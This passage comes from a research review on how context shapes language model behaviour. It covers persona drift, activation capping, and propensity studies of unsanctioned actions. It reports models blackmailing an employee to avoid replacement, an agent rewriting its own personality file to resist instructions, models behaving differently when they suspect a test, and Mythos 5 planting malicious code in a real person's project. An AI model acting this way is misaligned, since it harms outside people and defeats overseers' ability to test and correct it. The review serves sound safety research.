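The 60 runs were spread over eight cells (four models in two languages), an average of 7.5 per cell, and the published p-value is consistent with an analysis that treats each run as one observation. The project's *Research Log* (2026) lists only five runs per cell for EXAONE and Mistral. If the cells were roughly equal in size, the published figures imply that the model accounted for about 31 percent of the variance, the interaction for 10 percent, language for 2 percent and differences between runs in the same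 cell for 58 percent. Different results in a few runs could push a p-value of 0.039 above 0.05. The test also assumes similar variance in every cell, but the standard deviation of survival was 9.9 points for Mistral and 29.4 for Haiku.

The language comparison had a flaw as well. In early runs, all the Korean-speaking agents died while 58 percent of the English-speaking ones survived, but the team then noticed that the English prompt contained more survival advice. According to the log, they discovered this on 2 February 2026 and completed the EXAONE and Mistral runs on 4 February, but the log doesn't record which prompts those runs used. If the advice still differed, the weights interacted with a combination of language and advice, which is still an interaction between weights and context but not the one Jeong names.

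Two of Jeong's other figures are unreliable. Jeong writes that an agent's starting place explained up to 49.5 percent of the variance in behaviour. On the project's page, *Agora-12*, 49.5 percent is the survival rate of agents that started in the market, compared with 6.9 percent for the plaza, so the paper seems to have reported a survival rate as a share of variance. Jeong also defines an index of persona sensitivity as the difference between the best and worst survival rates, and gives Mistral a value of 950, though survival rates cannot differ by more than 100 percentage points.

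Mistral agents survived 95 percent of the time as a "Citizen" and 15 percent as a "Merchant". For EXAONE the rates were 55 and 20 percent. The project's pages describe EXAONE as barely moving, although its rate fell by 35 points. All four rates are multiples of five, which would fit 20 agents per combination of model and role. If there were 20, and the agents were independent, the difference between the two models' swings would have a z-score of about 2.6. But agents who trade with one another are not independent. The swap of roles was meant to hold starting position constant. *The Agora*, a map of the game, includes a warning that the project's wider comparison of personas mixes persona with starting position.

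Jeong ranks these data as case reports, which can show that something exists and suggest hypotheses, and that ranking seems right. The game illustrates an interaction well, but Romanou and colleagues' padding results are much better evidence of one.

### Mapping the default character

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Earlier research had found that some character traits correspond to directions in the space of these numbers, so that a reply with more of the trait lies further along the direction. Lu and colleagues asked whether the Assistant, the default character, also has such a direction in three open models, Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Their procedure had five steps.

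1. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each.
2. They put 240 questions to the model under every system prompt, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 replies per role. They collected another 1,200 replies from the default character.
3. A second language model sorted the replies by whether the model had taken on the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers dropped the failures.
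4. They averaged the activations over all the words of the remaining replies for a role, using a layer in the middle of the model. The result is the role vector.
5. They applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the direction along which a set of vectors differs most, then the next such direction, and so on.

The first component was almost the same in all three models, with the roles' positions on it correlating above 0.92 between models. Bards, ghosts and tricksters were at one end, and reviewers, analysts and consultants at the other. The researchers then placed the default character in the same space. On the first component, it was 0.03 from the consultants' end, on a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. On the other components, it was somewhere in the middle.

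The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the default character's average activations minus the average of the role vectors. It closely resembles the first component in direction. A reply's position on the axis is the projection of its activations, a single number that is high when they resemble the Assistant's.

The first component depends on the list of roles, much as a variance share depends on the population. A list with fewer roles like ghost and more like accountant might have produced a different first component. All the components together accounted for only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activations across ordinary chat replies. The rest presumably reflects the replies' subject matter and sentence structure. The axis is a real regularity in these models, but it captures a small part of what happens inside them.

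Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects behaviour by steering the models, which means adding a multiple of the axis to their activations while they write. They used roles close to the Assistant, which the models normally take on while still identifying as an AI. When Qwen was told it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named Alibaba as its developer. When steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering produced mystical, theatrical prose.

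Pretrained models without post-training help to test the character reading. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the post-trained versions of two models and used it to steer the pretrained versions. The text shifted towards helpful professions such as therapist and consultant, and mentions of spiritual purposes became rarer. So post-training seems to have built the Assistant largely from human types that the model already knew, which is good evidence for the first two parts of the reading. It is less clear that the context picks out one character at a time, since a point on an axis could equally be a blend of several characters.

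### What moves a model away from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues next tested the models in conversations of up to 15 turns. Language models played the users, each with a short backstory and a topic, in four settings: coding help, writing help, therapy-like conversations, and philosophical discussion of AI. Each setting had 100 conversations for every pairing of a model with a simulated user, and the models had no system prompt.

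In coding and writing, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the Assistant's normal range. In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved steadily towards the other end. This held for all three models, whichever of the three user-playing models they talked to.

The researchers then grouped the users' messages by the position of the reply that followed. Requests for a checklist, technical questions and edits kept the model near the Assistant. Four kinds of message came before replies far from it:

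- pressing the model to reflect on its own workings
- demanding an account of its experiences
- asking for writing in a particular author's voice
- disclosing emotional distress

To measure how much the latest message matters, Lu and colleagues converted each of 15,000 user messages into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and used these to predict the next reply's position on the axis. The messages predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variance in position, but only 10 percent of the variance in the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position.

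A model with no momentum could produce both figures. Suppose a reply's position depends only on the latest message and chance, with the message accounting for 65 percent of the variance. Suppose also that the effects of successive messages have a correlation of 0.55, since a distressed user usually stays distressed. The latest message would then predict about 10 percent of the variance in the change. Most of the change would come from chance and from differences in the previous message that cannot be predicted from the latest one.

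"Drift" is therefore a slightly misleading word, because it suggests that the model changes by itself. Going by these figures, the model mostly follows the user, and a practical request would bring it back to its default character. But the analysis can't rule out a direct effect of conversation history, because late messages differ from early ones. A crossed design would test this more cleanly by sending the same message at the start of one conversation and at the end of another.

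Distance from the Assistant is loosely associated with worse behaviour. Lu and colleagues opened conversations by assigning each of the 275 roles and asking an unrelated question, then made a harmful request. The position of the first reply on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful replies to the second message at 0.39 to 0.52, which corresponds to 15 to 27 percent of the variance. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. The axis measures how far the model has moved from its default character but doesn't identify the character it has adopted.

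In one case study, a simulated user insisted that Qwen was more than a pattern matcher. Qwen's first replies hedged, but by the time the user mentioned worried relatives, it was telling the user that they were not losing touch with reality and calling them a pioneer. The researchers picked this case because it went badly, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

### Activation capping

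Lu and colleagues also tried to hold the models in place, with a method they call activation capping. While the model writes, software checks the position on the axis at several layers and corrects it if it falls below a minimum:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the Assistant Axis (scaled to length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along that axis and τ is the minimum allowed position. If τ is 5 and the position is 2, the smaller of −3 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds 3v and the position becomes 5. If the position is 7, the formula changes nothing. The method leaves the stored weights and the context unchanged, but it changes how the weights turn a context into probabilities, so a capped model has a different norm of reaction.

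The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their collected replies and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. When they replayed the worrying conversations with the same user messages, the capped models hedged about their own consciousness and encouraged distressed users to talk to other people.

To measure any loss of ability, they ran four tests, covering instruction-following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. The best settings did not noticeably lower any score and slightly raised a few. However, they chose those settings from many candidates partly for their scores on the same four tests, which makes any loss look smaller than it would on new tests.

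The tests also leave out the tasks where a cap is most likely to hurt. Someone who asks for a villain's monologue or a rough, ironic essay wants the model to leave the Assistant's usual range, and Lu and colleagues found that requests for a specific voice do move it out. The chosen minimum is roughly the Assistant's average position, so the cap probably alters many ordinary replies as well. The method also needs access to the activations, which only the developer has for a commercial model. All three models are smaller than the leading ones and ran without extended reasoning, so it is unclear whether the strongest current models have such an axis or drift along it.

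### Earlier answers as examples

Both the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies affect what the model writes next in a conversation. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied this in *CAPE* by giving seven models from 2023 and 2024 a 120-item personality questionnaire. They asked each question in a fresh conversation, then again in one continuous conversation that kept all the earlier questions and answers.

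They ran the questionnaire three times per condition and counted how many items got the same score every time. The table gives the percentages for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| What the researchers varied | Fresh conversations | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87 | 92 |
| Temperature | 41 | 72 |
| Wording of the answer options | 12 | 70 |
| Order of the answer options | 12 | 59 |

Random choices among five options would agree on about 4 percent of items, so when the options changed, the answers in fresh conversations were not far from guesswork. Sandhan and colleagues attribute the improvement to in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. Here, the examples are the model's own earlier answers.

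Conversation history did not always help. Llama 3.1 8B gained little under several of the changes, and GPT-4 Turbo became less consistent when the researchers varied the instructions.

More consistent answers do not necessarily reflect the model's character more accurately. In the continuous conversation, the trait scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo moved far from those in fresh conversations. Answers can also become more consistent because a model keeps choosing the same option. The answers of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B depended heavily on the preceding conversation and changed with the order of the questions.

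So a questionnaire can yield steady scores that depend partly on the first few answers. Some of the extra scatter that Wang and colleagues found in models, compared with people, may disappear when the models can see their previous answers, as people can remember theirs.

### A role that fades

Over a long conversation, a model's expression of an assigned role differs from its questionnaire answers. In a second experiment, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had the models talk for 18 turns with a partner instructed to listen, ask simple questions and share no opinions. The models filled in the ADHD questionnaire after turns 6, 12 and 18, and the three observer models rated the conversation up to that point.

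Between turn 6 and turn 18, the average self-report changed by 0.2 points or less for every assigned persona, while the observers' ratings fell by 3.5 points for the high persona and 2.4 for the moderate one. For the high persona, the ratings fell most for GPT 5.1 (5.5 points) and least for Claude (1.6). Each rating covered the whole conversation so far, so the personas may have faded more in the last turns alone than these figures suggest.

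A simple explanation for the steady self-reports is that the questionnaire asks about symptoms and the persona prompt, which describes symptoms, is still in the context at turn 18. The model can take its answers from the prompt even if it has not behaved accordingly for the last ten turns. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues regard stable self-reports as an important prerequisite for using models to simulate people, but a researcher who checked only the questionnaire would have missed that the model's behavior matched the persona less and less.

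The observers agreed less as the conversations went on, with reliability falling from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18, so the size of the decline they observed is less certain. Some decline is still plausible, and Lu and colleagues cite earlier work by Li and colleagues, which found that models lose a persona within a few turns because their attention to the system prompt fades.

The results of the two drift experiments are compatible if the latest messages strongly influence how a model behaves. In one experiment, a model moves away from its default character, and in the other, an assigned character weakens, presumably back towards the default. Neutral questions about someone's day do little to prompt a model to sound inattentive, whereas a user in distress or a challenge about consciousness can prompt it to stop sounding like a consultant.

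### Replies as environment

At the start of a conversation, somebody else has written the model's whole context, but after the first exchange the model has written part of it. If c₁ is the first context, y₁ the model's reply and u₂ the user's next message, the second context is c₁ followed by y₁ and u₂, and u₂ is partly a reaction to y₁. In Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' second experiment, the partner contributed so little that most of the context was the model's own text.

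People also choose part of their environment, as a sociable child does by seeking out company. Chance plays a larger part in shaping a language model's environment. Two copies with identical weights and the same first prompt may give different first replies because of random sampling, and each reply then becomes part of that copy's context for the next turn.

This complicates the division of variance into shares. If a model tends to write warm replies and users respond by confiding in it, the weights produce the warmth of the later conversation through the context. A study that compares whole conversations will attribute all of that warmth to the model. A study that replays fixed user messages, as Lu and colleagues did for activation capping, removes this feedback and measures only the model's response to a given history. Both methods are legitimate, but they measure different things and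 can give different shares for the same model.

Agents that keep files between sessions can extend the loop over weeks. Jeong describes an agent on the OpenClaw platform whose operator had allowed it to edit the file that defined its personality. Over 30 days the file changed 14 times, and the agent made 12 of those changes. It removed the phrase "eager to please" and gave itself the right to push back against instructions. The weights stayed the same throughout. This is a single case that relies on the agent's own comparison of the file's versions, so it doesn't show how common such changes are. It does show that an agent's context can come partly from earlier output of the same weights.

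### Training for consistency, and canalization

Developers can also try to train a model to be less sensitive to context. One approach is to take a context c and an altered version c′ that should not change the answer, such as the same question with an irrelevant remark added. The developer records the model's reply to c, then adjusts the weights until the model replies to c′ in the same way. Doing this for many pairs flattens the norm of reaction across those contexts.

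Biologists call the corresponding property of organisms canalization, the tendency of development to reach the same result despite disturbances. C. H. Waddington pictured development as a marble rolling down a hillside with valleys. A sideways push doesn't change where the marble ends up if its valley is deep, but can send it into the next valley if its own is shallow. Lu and colleagues found that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant, which in Waddington's picture puts the default character in a rather shallow valley.

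Claude 3 Haiku's choices in the survival game hardly changed with language or persona, and Jeong hypothesizes that heavy post-training had canalized the model. Despite these steady choices, Haiku had the most variable survival rate of the four models.

Jeong also compared models from three families before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning made the models' recall of facts less resistant to small disturbances in one family and more resistant in another, and made no difference in the third. The effect of instruction tuning therefore seems to depend on the model, though three families are a very small sample.

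Training for consistency can also go too far, since a model still has to follow instructions. Jeong separates stability under irrelevant changes from flexibility under relevant ones, and notes that someone has to decide which changes to a prompt count as new information and which as noise. Typos are easy to classify, but a user's mention of being upset is harder, since a good reply should take the distress into account without the model giving up its judgment.

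A developer can train a model only on the contexts that someone thought to include. A canalized trait can hide genetic differences, which reappear when an unusual stress disrupts normal development. Two models whose behavior is equally stable across the training contexts may likewise differ sharply in a context that nobody tried.

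## Unsanctioned actions and the situations that elicit them

A model that runs as an agent can send emails, edit files or hide a message from the people it works for. Researchers call such an action unsanctioned when the model takes it on its own and the action breaches norms or those people's intentions. They also distinguish capability, whether a model can do something, from propensity, how likely it is to do it when the situation allows. Propensity is harder to measure because unsanctioned actions are rare, so researchers have to build situations in which they might occur.

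### The blackmail scenario

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as email assistants at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model was due to be replaced, and the emails showed that an employee who stood in its way was having an affair. Models sometimes blackmailed the employee.

The models may have resorted to blackmail because they have a general tendency to preserve themselves, or because the scenario pushed them towards it, as a carefully built text might push a model towards almost any act. Both explanations predict the same result. The researchers measured b(θ, c) in one context, which they had found by looking for one where b was high.

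In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) point out that, according to the blackmail study's own supplementary materials, the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. In their view, the result shows that models can produce harmful behaviour but reveals little about how often they would do so in a less contrived setting.

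Summerfield and colleagues also criticize the wider research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. They compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and her trainers took this as evidence of grammar. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without noticing. Summerfield and colleagues think researchers who write scheming scenarios may also be unknowingly prompting the behavior they report.

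They also complain of missing control conditions. In some studies, researchers tell a model both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down, then report that it sometimes resists shutdown. As a control, they could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also inform it that another is better. If it wavered just as much over desserts, its wavering over shutdown would be poor evidence of self-preservation.

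The criticism is convincing against claims about how often models would blackmail people, but weaker against the study as a demonstration, because a single case is enough to show that a model's safeguards can fail. Lynch and colleagues also ran some control versions without the threat or the conflict of goals.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario on two of Alibaba's open models. Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed the employee in 121 of 240 runs, and the smaller Qwen3-8B did so in 1 of 400. It is hard to learn much from one such rate, because the smaller model may have lacked the capability to piece the emails together.

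The researchers had also trained a version of the larger model to accept facts stated in its prompt. They gave this version various goals, and it resorted to blackmail in 42 of 240 runs when the goal was in the system prompt and in 23 of 240 when the same goal was in a marked block elsewhere. The rate rose only when the goal put results above ethics and appeared in the system prompt.

### Twelve factors, varied independently

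A better test changes one part of a situation at a time and measures how the behaviour responds. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) did this with 23 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The team, also at AISI, built 11 scenarios from six basic situations. In one, the model sorts workplace messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the model. In another, it filters spam and can bury a security alert. A second language model used a written description to judge whether each run contained the unsanctioned action.

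The researchers varied 12 factors. They called six of them strategic because these affect whether an unsanctioned action would help the model reach a goal or stay in operation.

| Factor | Group | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Strategic | Whether the system prompt gives the model a goal |
| Goal conflict | Strategic | Whether people's plans conflict with that goal |
| Threat | Strategic | Whether the model faces replacement or a milder threat |
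| Oversight | Strategic | Whether a person will review the model's actions |
| Efficacy | Strategic | Whether the unsanctioned action would work |
| Reasoning privacy | Strategic | Whether people can supposedly read the model's reasoning |
| Warning | Other | Whether the prompt tells the model to avoid misaligned actions |
| Independence | Other | Whether the model should act alone or consult people |
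| Reasoning instruction | Other | How the model should think about the task |
| Filler | Other | How much irrelevant material surrounds the task |
| Date | Other | The calendar date of the scenario |
| Reasoning label | Other | The name of the marker around the model's reasoning |

These factors have about 7.4 million combinations of values, far too many to run, so the researchers drew the value of each factor randomly and independently for each run and collected 628,653 runs. Because the draws are independent, runs with and without a threat, for example, have nearly the same mix of the other factors, so a difference between them comes from the threat.

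They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the probability P of an unsanctioned action:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + w₁(F₁) + w₂(F₂) + … + w₁₂(F₁₂))))

Here F₁ to F₁₂ are the values of the factors, the term a sets the baseline rate for a given model and scenario, and wᵢ(Fᵢ) is the fitted weight for the value of factor i. The odds, P divided by 1 − P, are exp(a + w₁(F₁) + … + w₁₂(F₁₂)), so changing one factor multiplies the odds by a fixed amount.

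Suppose the fit gives goal conflict a w of 0.35 when it is present and −0.35 when it is absent. Adding the conflict raises the sum by 0.7, which multiplies the odds by exp(0.7), an odds ratio of about 2. If a model acted in 5 percent of runs without the conflict, its odds would rise from 1:19 to about 2:19, a rate of about 9.5 percent.

When the researchers fitted several models together, they gave each pair of model and scenario its own a but used the same w's for all of them. This assumes that the models' curves are parallel on the odds scale (the earlier section on heritability explained why the choice of scale matters), so testing whether models respond differently requires comparing separate fits.

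### What changed the models' behaviour

Four factors had the largest effects: a stated goal, a conflict with that goal, a warning against misaligned actions, and instructions about acting independently. Two of these are strategic.

Järviniemi and colleagues compared the two groups by measuring how much better the formula predicted the data with the strategic factors alone, with the others alone, and with all 12. For example, if these improvements were 60, 50 and 100 units, the strategic share would be (60 − 50 + 100) / 200, or 55 percent. The actual share was slightly over half on average and between 30 and 70 percent for most of the 17 models with enough data. The researchers found no clear trend with model capability.

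This share has the weakness Lewontin identified in heritability, because it depends on which factors the researchers chose and how often each value occurred. The researchers say they do not know whether half is high or low. The share also depends on the scenarios. In four of them, the "unsanctioned" act could have been well meant or a mistake, and without those four, strategic factors explained substantially less of the more capable models' behaviour.

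One of the four situations accounts for much of the effect of goal conflict. In it, a user asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and in some versions the model's assigned goal favours the purchase. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no conflict, but often asked the user to confirm first when there was one. This counts as unsanctioned in the study because the decision was urgent, though many employers would call it good judgment.

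The direction of the effects was more consistent than their size. The researchers fitted the formula separately to each of the 253 pairs of model and scenario. Where a stated goal or a goal conflict had a clear effect, it raised the rate of unsanctioned behaviour in 92 percent of cases. The researchers take this as evidence of a general propensity. A simpler explanation is that a model that bends a rule may be following its system prompt, since one of the goals given to the model was to put practical results ahead of abstract principles. Summerfield and colleagues argue that this would be much less worrying than a goal the model formed on its own.

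Models took unsanctioned actions at similar rates whether or not those actions were likely to succeed. In some runs, for example, the prompt mentioned that someone else was checking the same records, so concealing a problem would achieve nothing. If models weighed the consequences of their actions, unsanctioned behaviour should have been much rarer in these runs, but the effect was small. The researchers regard this as some evidence that models respond more to the prominent elements of a story than to likely outcomes. They also note that the models may have missed the information about whether an action would work, because it was often subtle, whereas threats and conflicts took up several paragraphs.

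Small changes of wording, such as rephrasing the user's request, had practically no effect, as in the paraphrase experiments on accuracy and preferences. But whether a security alert was written theatrically greatly affected whether models dismissed it as spam.

### Where models respond in opposite directions

The effect of irrelevant filler depended on the model's developer. In a typical case, the researchers gave the model six false security alerts to review instead of two. With more filler, Anthropic's models behaved worse, Meta's behaved better, Google's hardly changed, and OpenAI's varied.

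This is an interaction between weights and environment, and no change of scale can remove it because the curves slope in opposite directions. The curves need not cross, however, and the study does not report whether filler reversed the ranking of any two models.

In the published counts, some model rankings reverse between scenarios. In the chip-purchase scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 took the unsanctioned action in 344 of 2,420 runs (14 percent) and GPT-5 in none of 350. In another scenario, where the model compiles a security review and should flag a mistaken automated decision, GPT-5 failed to flag it in 678 of 2,248 runs (30 percent) and Opus 4.5 in none of 224.

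These differences may say little about motives. Confusion about the task explains some of the failures in the security review.

### Circular analysis

When Järviniemi and colleagues first ran their scenarios, they typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour. They had to rewrite some scenarios heavily, trying about a dozen changes, before any appeared. Most researchers in this field face the same problem, and the usual solution can produce false findings.

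Suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of a scenario in which a model is threatened with replacement, and the true rate of misbehaviour is 2 percent in every version, with or without the threat. With 50 runs per version, there is about an 80 percent chance that at least one version will show three or more cases, a rate of at least 6 percent. The researcher keeps that version, removes the threat and runs it again. The rate will probably fall to around 2 percent, and the threat will seem to have tripled it. The rate fell because the first result was high by luck, and results picked for being extreme tend to be less extreme when repeated, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

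Circular analysis is the error of choosing a case because of a result and then using that result as evidence. In this example, running the original version again would reveal the error. A subtler form persists even with fresh data. After a dozen rounds of rewording, the researcher may have found phrases that do elicit the behaviour, but only alongside the threat, because they never tested the phrases without it. Removing the threat then breaks the tuned combination, and the rate falls. The researcher concludes that models misbehave when threatened, but the evidence covers only one unusual text.

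Järviniemi and colleagues took two main precautions. They tested each scenario change on random combinations of the 12 factors and kept it only if it raised the average rate across many situations. They chose the test models at random, so the scenarios were not tailored to one model. They also registered their research questions and main analyses in advance.

The first precaution was only partial. The researchers expected more misbehaviour under pressure, so they sampled the stressful values more often, with a goal conflict in 75 percent of runs and a threat of replacement in half. Their tuning therefore favoured those conditions, which could exaggerate their effects. The researchers acknowledge this but don't consider it a major limitation.

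The precautions also do not make the scenarios typical. Models took the unsanctioned action in 21 percent of all runs, but only because the researchers had optimised the scenarios to produce it and sampled some combinations more than others. The study is good evidence about which changes raise or lower the rate within these scenarios, but the 21 percent figure is almost useless for estimating how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

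### Being tested as an environment

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. Artificial scenarios often contain clues, such as the suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results that Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) mention in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. If a model responds to such clues, a test is one more environment in its norm of reaction, and the model may behave differently there than in use.

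Suppose a model misbehaves 10 percent of the time in situations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 80 percent of tests and mistakes 5 percent of ordinary use for a test, it will misbehave in 2 percent of tests and 9.5 percent of ordinary use. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, if a model acts more recklessly in them because it assumes that nobody can get hurt.

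There are two common ways to measure a model's awareness that it is being tested. The unprompted measure counts how often the model mentions, in its reasoning or answers, that it may be in a test. This tends to underestimate awareness, since a model may detect a test without mentioning it. The prompted measure shows a model a record of a conversation and asks whether it came from a test or from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, treat this as an upper bound, because a model that cannot tell the difference when asked is unlikely to do so unasked.

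Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 records, of which 413 came from tests. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest.

How well a model appears to distinguish tests from real use depends on the question it is asked. On the same records of coding and office tasks, GPT-5.4 called nearly all of them tests when asked where they came from, and almost none when asked what motivated them. Li and colleagues therefore chose the best questions for each model separately, since a fixed set understated some models' scores by up to 0.08. They also had six models each judge real-use records generated by all six. The model that generated the records accounted for 11 percent of the variance, and every judge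 found those from Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. A benchmark whose real-use records come mostly from one company's models could therefore rank the judges wrongly.

Summerfield and colleagues object to the word "awareness" here. They argue that sorting transcripts into tests and real conversations is like sorting photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes, which doesn't show that a program knows whether its own computer is indoors. That is a fair criticism of the prompted measure alone. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the activations linked to recognising a test, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. Recognising a test can therefore affect what a model does, whether or not that recognition counts as awareness.

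### The Claude 4.5 models

The three Claude 4.5 models, released in 2025, raised the subject of testing far more often than earlier ones. In the *Propensity Inference* scenarios, Opus 4.5 did so in about 30 percent of the runs the researchers checked and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in about 46 percent, compared with about 9 percent for the older Opus 4.1. These figures include runs where the model only raised the possibility that it was being tested. The rate also depended heavily on the scenario. For Opus 4.5, it was 69 percent in one email scenario and 2 percent in the scenario about the message recommending its discontinuation.

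In another scenario, the model reviews records of other copies of itself, some of which cheated on their tasks, and decides whether deployment should go ahead. The table compares two results for this scenario.

| Model | Mentioned a possible test (%) | Recommended deployment despite the cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91 | 0.5 |

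Claude Sonnet 4, the predecessor of Sonnet 4.5, recommended deployment in 52 percent of its runs. The newer models may be more honest or more thorough reviewers, or they may have behaved well because they suspected they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues considered estimating how much awareness of being tested changed behaviour, but their data did not provide strong evidence either way.

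Goal conflict also raised the odds that a model mentioned a test by at most a factor of 2, and oversight and efficacy had effects of similar size. So when a conflict changes a model's behaviour, part of the change may come from the model becoming more suspicious that it is being tested.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had models act as research assistants at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. When allowed to reason first, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that the scenario might be a test in 17 percent of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36 percent. None of the four models sabotaged anything.

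The researchers also investigated how models recognise a test. They collected records of their own staff's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and reran the same tasks in an improved simulation. The best model distinguished the simulated records from the real ones with only 62 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. The sabotage scenarios, run in the same simulation, were still easier to recognise as tests. The remaining clue seems to be the task itself, since few people give a model work that offers such a good opportunity for sabotage.

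Better simulation cannot hide that a task is unusual, but that may not matter. If a model also became suspicious of such tasks in real use, its behaviour in the test would still be a fair guide to its behaviour there.

Telling a model that the scenario is real does not seem to help much. In the blackmail rerun, the further-trained Qwen model blackmailed the employee in 13 of 120 runs when the prompt included no such statement. When the prompt described the mailbox as a live corporate account, the model did so in 8 to 20 of 120 runs, depending on where the statement appeared. These differences could easily be due to chance.

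### Mistaking the real world for a test

In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real person's software project while writing that the people it was targeting were simulated.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools that could not reach the internet. When the context fills up on long tasks, the software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. The investigators edited this summary to add evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with 16 edits. When the summary also contained an explicit order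 not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

With the same weights, the model produced a correct judgement when asked directly and a harmful act when it had an unfinished task. Five of the other six models in this experiment showed the same mismatch to some degree.

The investigators also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They then read the models' reasoning in the runs without an attempt to see why the models had stopped.

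| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (%) | Main reason for stopping otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1 | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | Harmful or out of scope |
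| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score but probably different propensities. If the obstacles were removed, GPT-5.5 would probably attack more often, but Opus 5.5 might not.

Anthropic's later models look much safer than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment (whether they act as people intend) was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of its runs. The investigators could not determine how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

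GPT-6 Astra poses the opposite problem. In 89 percent of its runs, it correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 percent could overstate what it would do to real targets. The investigators still recommend treating harmful acts in simulations as important evidence of misalignment, even when a model has written that nothing is real, because in July Mythos 5 wrote the same about people who were real.

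## Whether fixed weights have a disposition

A glass is fragile even if nothing ever hits it, because "fragile" describes how the glass would behave under certain conditions. Philosophers call such a property a disposition. "Honest", "cautious" and "biased" also name dispositions, and people often apply them to language models. But a model with the same weights can rank human lives differently for a school essay than for a vlog, so it is unclear whether a trait word describes the weights, the weights in one context, or nothing at all.

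### Fragile glasses and live wires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dispositions* (Choi and Fara, 2006) begins with the simple conditional analysis, in which an object is disposed to do M (the manifestation) in condition C (the stimulus) if and only if it would do M if C were the case. "Disposed to dissolve in water" specifies both, but "fragile" does not, and it is hard to say whether twisting counts as a stimulus or whether a collapsing house of cards counts as breaking. Trait words for models have the same gap. For example, "honest" doesn't specify who is asking, what they are asking about, or what instructions the model has.

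The analysis carries over easily to language models, with the weights θ as the object and a context c as the stimulus. Because chance affects the reply, "would do M" becomes "would do M with a certain probability". For a yes-or-no behaviour, that probability is the expected score b(θ, c). A researcher who estimates b(θ, c) has therefore measured a disposition.

The simple analysis has counterexamples. If someone drops a fragile glass packed in foam and it doesn't break, then on this analysis it was not disposed to break when struck. But the glass is still fragile, which is why people pack it in foam. The foam is a mask, which blocks the effect of a disposition without removing the disposition. An antidote masks a poison in the same way.

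Output filters can mask a language model's dispositions too. Many companies run a second program that reads a model's replies and withholds the dangerous ones, so the weights may still produce a recipe for a nerve agent that users never see.

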